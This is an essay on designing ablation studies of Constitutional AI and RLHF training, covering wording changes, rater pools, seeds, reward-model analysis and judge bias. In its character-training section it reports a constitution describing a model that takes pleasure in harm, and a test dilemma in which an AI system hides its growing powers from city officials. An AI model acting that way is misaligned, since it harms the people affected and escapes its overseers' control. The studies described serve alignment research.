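So the effects of the better wording and the refreshed reward model partly overlap. One possible reason is that the reward model had learned from the old rule's labels to penalise all criticism, and fresh labels corrected this but had less to correct under the new rule. Refusal rates near zero also have less room to fall, so the calculation is worth repeating with odds. Refreshing the reward model multiplies the odds of refusal by 0.46 under the old wording and by 0.74 under the new one, so the interaction remains.

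The three changes together produce a reduction of 28 points. Tested separately against the old system, they produce reductions of 20, 4 and 16 points, so a developer who added these results might expect 40.

Repeating the calculation for each group of users can reveal effects that the average hides. If half the users write in dialect, the raters' average effect of four points could be eight points for those users and zero for everyone else.

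### Why one run of each is not enough

The random seed determines the chance elements of training, such as the order of the data and the responses the policy samples, so the same recipe gives a somewhat different policy with a second seed. With only one seed, the table can't show whether the four-point effect of the raters is due to chance.

The developer should repeat all eight runs with several seeds, calculate each effect separately for each seed, and see how much it varies. If single runs vary independently with a standard deviation of 3 points, the main effects have a margin of error of about 5 points with three seeds and 2.6 with five, so only five seeds would reliably distinguish a four-point effect from zero. The margins for interactions are twice as wide. Each seed should also use newly drawn raters from both pools, or the results will apply only to the particular raters chosen and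 not to the pools.

Generating more responses from the same trained policy reduces the noise from randomness in its answers, but it doesn't replace extra seeds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) separated the sources of variation in six comparisons of fine-tuned models with a control. Randomness in the models' answers accounted for 73–96% of the variation and the scoring model for 2–16%, so scoring the same answers again would have helped little.

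### The ablations in the Constitutional AI paper

No published study appears to have crossed all three components. The paper that introduced Constitutional AI tested several parts of its own method, mostly one at a time:

| Component | Result | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Number of principles used for revisions | No significant effect on harmlessness | Reward-model scores of the revisions |
| Number of revisions, from none to four | Harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell with each | Reward-model scores of the revisions |
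| Critique before each revision | Helped small models, made almost no difference for large ones | Reward-model scores of the revisions |
| Judge model reasons before labelling | Policy slightly more harmless, slightly less helpful | Raters' comparisons of policies |
| Limits on the reasoning judge's labels | 20–80% slightly better than no limits, 40–60% better still | Mostly informal inspection |

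The results for principles, revisions and critiques apply to the rewritten responses, not to the policies later trained on them. Bai and colleagues expected a larger set of principles to make the revisions more varied, which would help reinforcement learning, but they didn't measure variety. They also warned that the reward model's scores become less reliable at the high end, where the later revisions scored. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful. This fits the finding that large models could do almost as well without critiques.

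The test of reasoning also changed other things. The judge that reasoned was a model already trained to be helpful, while the other was only pretrained. It also received its instructions in a different format, and the researchers limited its labels to between 40% and 60%. Any of these changes could have caused the small difference between the policies. The paper's main comparison, between Constitutional AI and RLHF, has a similar weakness because the policies differed in their starting models as well as the source of their labels. The RLHF policies started from a pretrained model, while the Constitutional AI policies started from one already fine-tuned on revisions.

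### Eleven constitutions, eleven tests

Character training is a form of Constitutional AI that gives a model a particular personality. The 2026 conference paper *Side Effects of Character Training* examined eleven versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, each trained on a different constitution of 10 to 15 statements about a trait such as humour, sarcasm or sycophancy. One constitution described a misaligned model that takes quiet pleasure in causing harm. The trained models came from *Open Character Training* (2025), which uses DPO to make a model's answers resemble those of a stronger model with the constitution in its prompt.

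The researchers scored all eleven models on all eleven constitutions with the method from *EigenBench* (2025). In this method, models answer moral dilemmas, other models judge which of two answers fits a constitution better, and these judgments are converted into Elo scores. On average, a model scored 156 points higher than the original Qwen on the constitution it was trained on. The largest gain was 241 points, for sycophancy, and the smallest was 15, for goodness.

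Training had two unintended effects. Any constitution other than goodness lowered a model's goodness score, even one about being loving. The researchers think Qwen's earlier training had already made it about as good as it could be by this measure, so most changes would make it worse. More surprisingly, the sarcastic model gained 140 points on the misalignment constitution, while the model trained on that constitution gained 115.

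Tone may explain part of that result. In one dilemma, a traffic system could hide its growing powers from city officials. The sarcastic model's answer mocked the idea and compared such a system to a dictator. That reads more like opposition than support, but a judge scoring for contempt or pleasure in causing discomfort could still rate the answer as misaligned. Some of the judges are misaligned models, and the researchers doubt whether such models can judge this constitution well.

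Each constitution also had only one trained model. The error bars come from resampling the judges' verdicts, so they don't show how much retraining the models would change the scores. Because the constitutions differ in every statement, the results can't show which statement about sarcasm caused the damage.

A smaller experiment crossed three of the trained models with three constitutions used as prompts. Training explained 78.5% of the variation in scores and prompts 21.5%, but these shares leave out the interaction between the two. The omission matters because the paper also reports that a prompt's effect depends on the model's training, with a loving prompt undoing most of the misaligned model's behaviour and harmful prompts barely affecting the loving model.

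### Dropping a principle or changing the raters

No published study seems to remove one principle at a time and retrain the model after each removal. The closest design is in *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which uses three constitutions that contain the same five rules and differ only in the reason given for following them: no reason, the fact that the constitution assigns them, or a value from which the other rules follow. The researchers trained a 20-billion-parameter model on each constitution, then applied reinforcement learning that pushed against the rules. If one version still follows the rules more closely than the others, the stated reason is a likely cause.

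A component can also seem to have no effect because scores on the chosen measure are already high and have little room to improve. *MedConstBench* (2026) tested ten models under four constitutions for medical ethics. Scores for acting in the patient's interest were already high and barely changed, while scores for respecting autonomy and for justice changed the most. An ablation scored only on the patient's interest would have made the constitutions seem to have almost no effect.

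The evidence on changing the raters is better. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) trained Llama models with DPO on PRISM ratings. One version used all 1,394 raters. Another used a panel of 145, drawn by lottery to match American adults on seven traits such as age, religion and education. A third kept everyone but weighted each rater by their chance of being on such a panel. GPT-5.2 then compared the models' answers on how well they followed a constitution that about 1,000 Americans had helped to write.

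With 8 billion parameters, the panel's model beat the full pool's model in 61.8% of comparisons, while the weighted version beat the full pool's model in only 52.0%. The researchers prove that the weighted objective equals the average objective over all the panels the lottery could draw, so representativeness alone is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The particular panel may have been a lucky draw. It also supplied only a tenth of the training comparisons, and because every model trained for the same number of steps, its model was trained on each one about 20 times instead of twice. Sana and colleagues checked this by training the panel's model for fewer steps, and the ranking of the versions didn't change. Training on several panels, and on random groups of 145 raters, would show how much of the gain comes from matching the population.

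Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, controlled the amount of data by training separate models on equal numbers of ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants. The participants, from the United States and Germany, rated responses drawn from a common set. The researchers repeated the training on seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The researchers found no significant effect of training for one quality on the other.

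How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging by 0.229, majority voting by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. The unanimous ratings may have done worst only because raters disagreed on about 85% of responses, which left little data. But averaging and majority voting both leave one label per response, so the difference between them probably comes from the information that a majority vote discards.

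### Tests that don't retrain the policy

The cheapest approach is to take an existing reward model and look for what it rewards. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the responses in HH-RLHF for features such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. They then fitted the rewards with a regression:

r(x, y) = α_x + Σ β_k · t_k(x, y) + error

Here t_k is 1 if the response has feature k and 0 if it doesn't, β_k is the reward for that feature, and α_x is a constant for each prompt, so only responses to the same prompt are compared. (These β's are unrelated to the KL penalty.) Before training on HH-RLHF, the reward model scored a harmless response 0.85 points lower than a harmful one with the same other features. After training, it scored the harmless response 2.09 points higher. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

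A regression can't show that a feature caused the reward. Length was not among the features, so if helpful responses tend to be longer, part of the reward for helpfulness may be a reward for length. The labels are also uncertain. When two smaller models labelled a sample, their labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness but had little or no correlation with them for eloquence and tone. The regression also doesn't show whether a preference came from the raters, the instructions or the base model.

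The study is often associated with a 26% rate of "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher. According to the paper's results, this is the rate across all 160,800 pairs in the dataset, although the abstract gives it as the rate for pairs on which the labelling model disagreed with people. The reward model ranked 18% of all pairs wrongly both before and after training on them, and another 8% wrongly only afterwards. The labelling model had no preference on 73% of pairs. If that share was the same whether or not the reward model was right, the resistance rate on pairs where the labelling model disagreed with people would be about 54%. Because raters so often disagree with each other, the overall 26% error rate may largely reflect noisy labels.

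Different explanations can also fit the same preference data equally well. Clifford and colleagues had two language models propose principles to explain the choices in PRISM. One list stressed understanding people's feelings and relationships, and the other stressed inviting users to say more and giving practical advice. The lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of choices correctly, so accuracy is no reason to prefer either explanation.

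Editing responses is closer to an experiment. In *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models*, GPT-4o-mini rewrote 200 rejected responses to follow one principle at a time, and two reward models scored each response before and after. The average change in score measures a reward model's sensitivity to that principle. However, rewards generally rose whatever the principle, probably because GPT-4o-mini also made the text clearer and better formatted. Rewriting the responses with no principle would provide a control, as rewriting undisputed clauses alongside disputed ones did for Han and Kim. For example, if editing for honesty raises the reward by 1.2 and a rewrite with no principle raises it by 0.9, honesty accounts for only 0.3 of the increase.

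Revel and colleagues ran a similar test in which a model reworded responses without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with people fell from 74% to 71%, and errors became more likely when the rejected response sounded more positive after rewording. *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) applies the idea to prompts, changing one concept at a time and scoring the effect on the model's output. Such edits can show what a scorer or a model reacts to, but not whether a policy would learn to produce the edited kind of response during training.

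Best-of-n sampling resembles training more closely. The developer generates 16 responses to each prompt once, has the reward model from each combination of wording and raters select the response it scores highest, and compares the selections. This isolates the effect of the labels with little compute, because every reward model selects from the same responses. But the policy never changes, so the test can't measure drift, and it will miss behaviour that starts out rare. A type of response that the starting policy produces once in 1,000 attempts appears in only 1.6% of sets of 16, although reinforcement learning might make it common.

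Putting a constitution in the prompt doesn't have the same effect as training on it. In *Side Effects of Character Training*, training on the mathematical constitution raised the model's score on the mathematical trait by 223 points, while using it as a prompt lowered the score by 26. The link between sarcasm and misalignment didn't appear in the prompted models.

### Cost and scale

Eight combinations with five seeds each require 40 training runs, which no developer will pay for at frontier scale. Labels are expensive too, since the design above needs 80,000 human comparisons, with new raters for each seed and 2,000 fresh comparisons for each refreshed run.

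A common way to save money is to run only half of the combinations, chosen so that each setting appears equally often. The resulting estimates can be badly wrong when components interact. Suppose the developer had run only the four combinations that gave 24, 36, 20 and 12 in the invented table. Representative raters would average (36 + 12)/2 = 24 and contractors (24 + 20)/2 = 22. The representative raters would seem to raise refusals by two points when they actually lower them by four, because the estimate also includes the interaction between wording and refreshing.

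It is safer to run the full design on a small model, with best-of-n as a first screen, and then make one check at full scale. For that check, the developer reverses only the suspected change in the finished recipe. In the invented table, restoring the old wording to the final system would raise refusals from 12% to 20%. The check takes one extra run and measures the change's effect with everything else at its new setting, which is the effect that matters for the decision. A single run is subject to chance, so it can confirm only a large effect.

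Small-model results do not always transfer, because effects can shrink or grow with model size. The advantage of critiques nearly disappeared in larger models, while the weighted raters' advantage over the full pool doubled between 1 and 8 billion parameters. Christian and colleagues found that the difference between Llama's preference for "freedom" and Gemma's for "love" generally grew with model size. Results can also differ between models of similar size. *Context Awareness* fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models with the same eleven personalities on data that tends to make models broadly misaligned. Every personality reduced the resulting misalignment in Qwen. Most also reduced it in Llama, but sarcasm made it far worse.

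A developer should repeat a small experiment on at least two base models and three sizes. If the effect keeps its direction and shrinks or grows steadily as model size increases, the developer has some basis for extrapolating. If it changes direction between base models, the developer still learns that the effect needs testing on the large model.

### Judges that share the bias

An evaluator with the same bias as the training labels can make a harmful change look like an improvement. If one judge both labels the training data and scores the eight policies, and it favors long answers, the policy that writes the longest answers will probably score well.

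Some of the evaluator's errors cancel. If it mistakes 5% of answers for refusals under all eight combinations, the differences between them stay the same. Errors distort the comparison when they depend on the component being tested, for example if the new wording produces longer answers that the evaluator overrates.

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using judge models from different vendors, but a mixed panel removes only the biases that its members don't share. In SEAL, on pairs that the reward model consistently ranked against the human label, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the reward model in 66% of the cases where it had a preference. The labels may have been careless and both models right, or both models may have had the same bias, and their agreement doesn't show which explanation is correct.

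People have to check whether the judge favours one wording or one group of raters, but they don't need to rate every answer. The developer can have them rate a random sample of 200 answers from each of the eight combinations, without telling them which combination an answer came from, and correct the judge's figure for each combination by the average difference between their ratings and the judge's. If people and the judge disagree on 15% of answers, the rate Ali and colleagues found when they checked their scoring model against experts, the correction adds a margin of error of about 4 points to each main effect. The check takes 1,600 human judgments and would reveal a bias of more than a few points.
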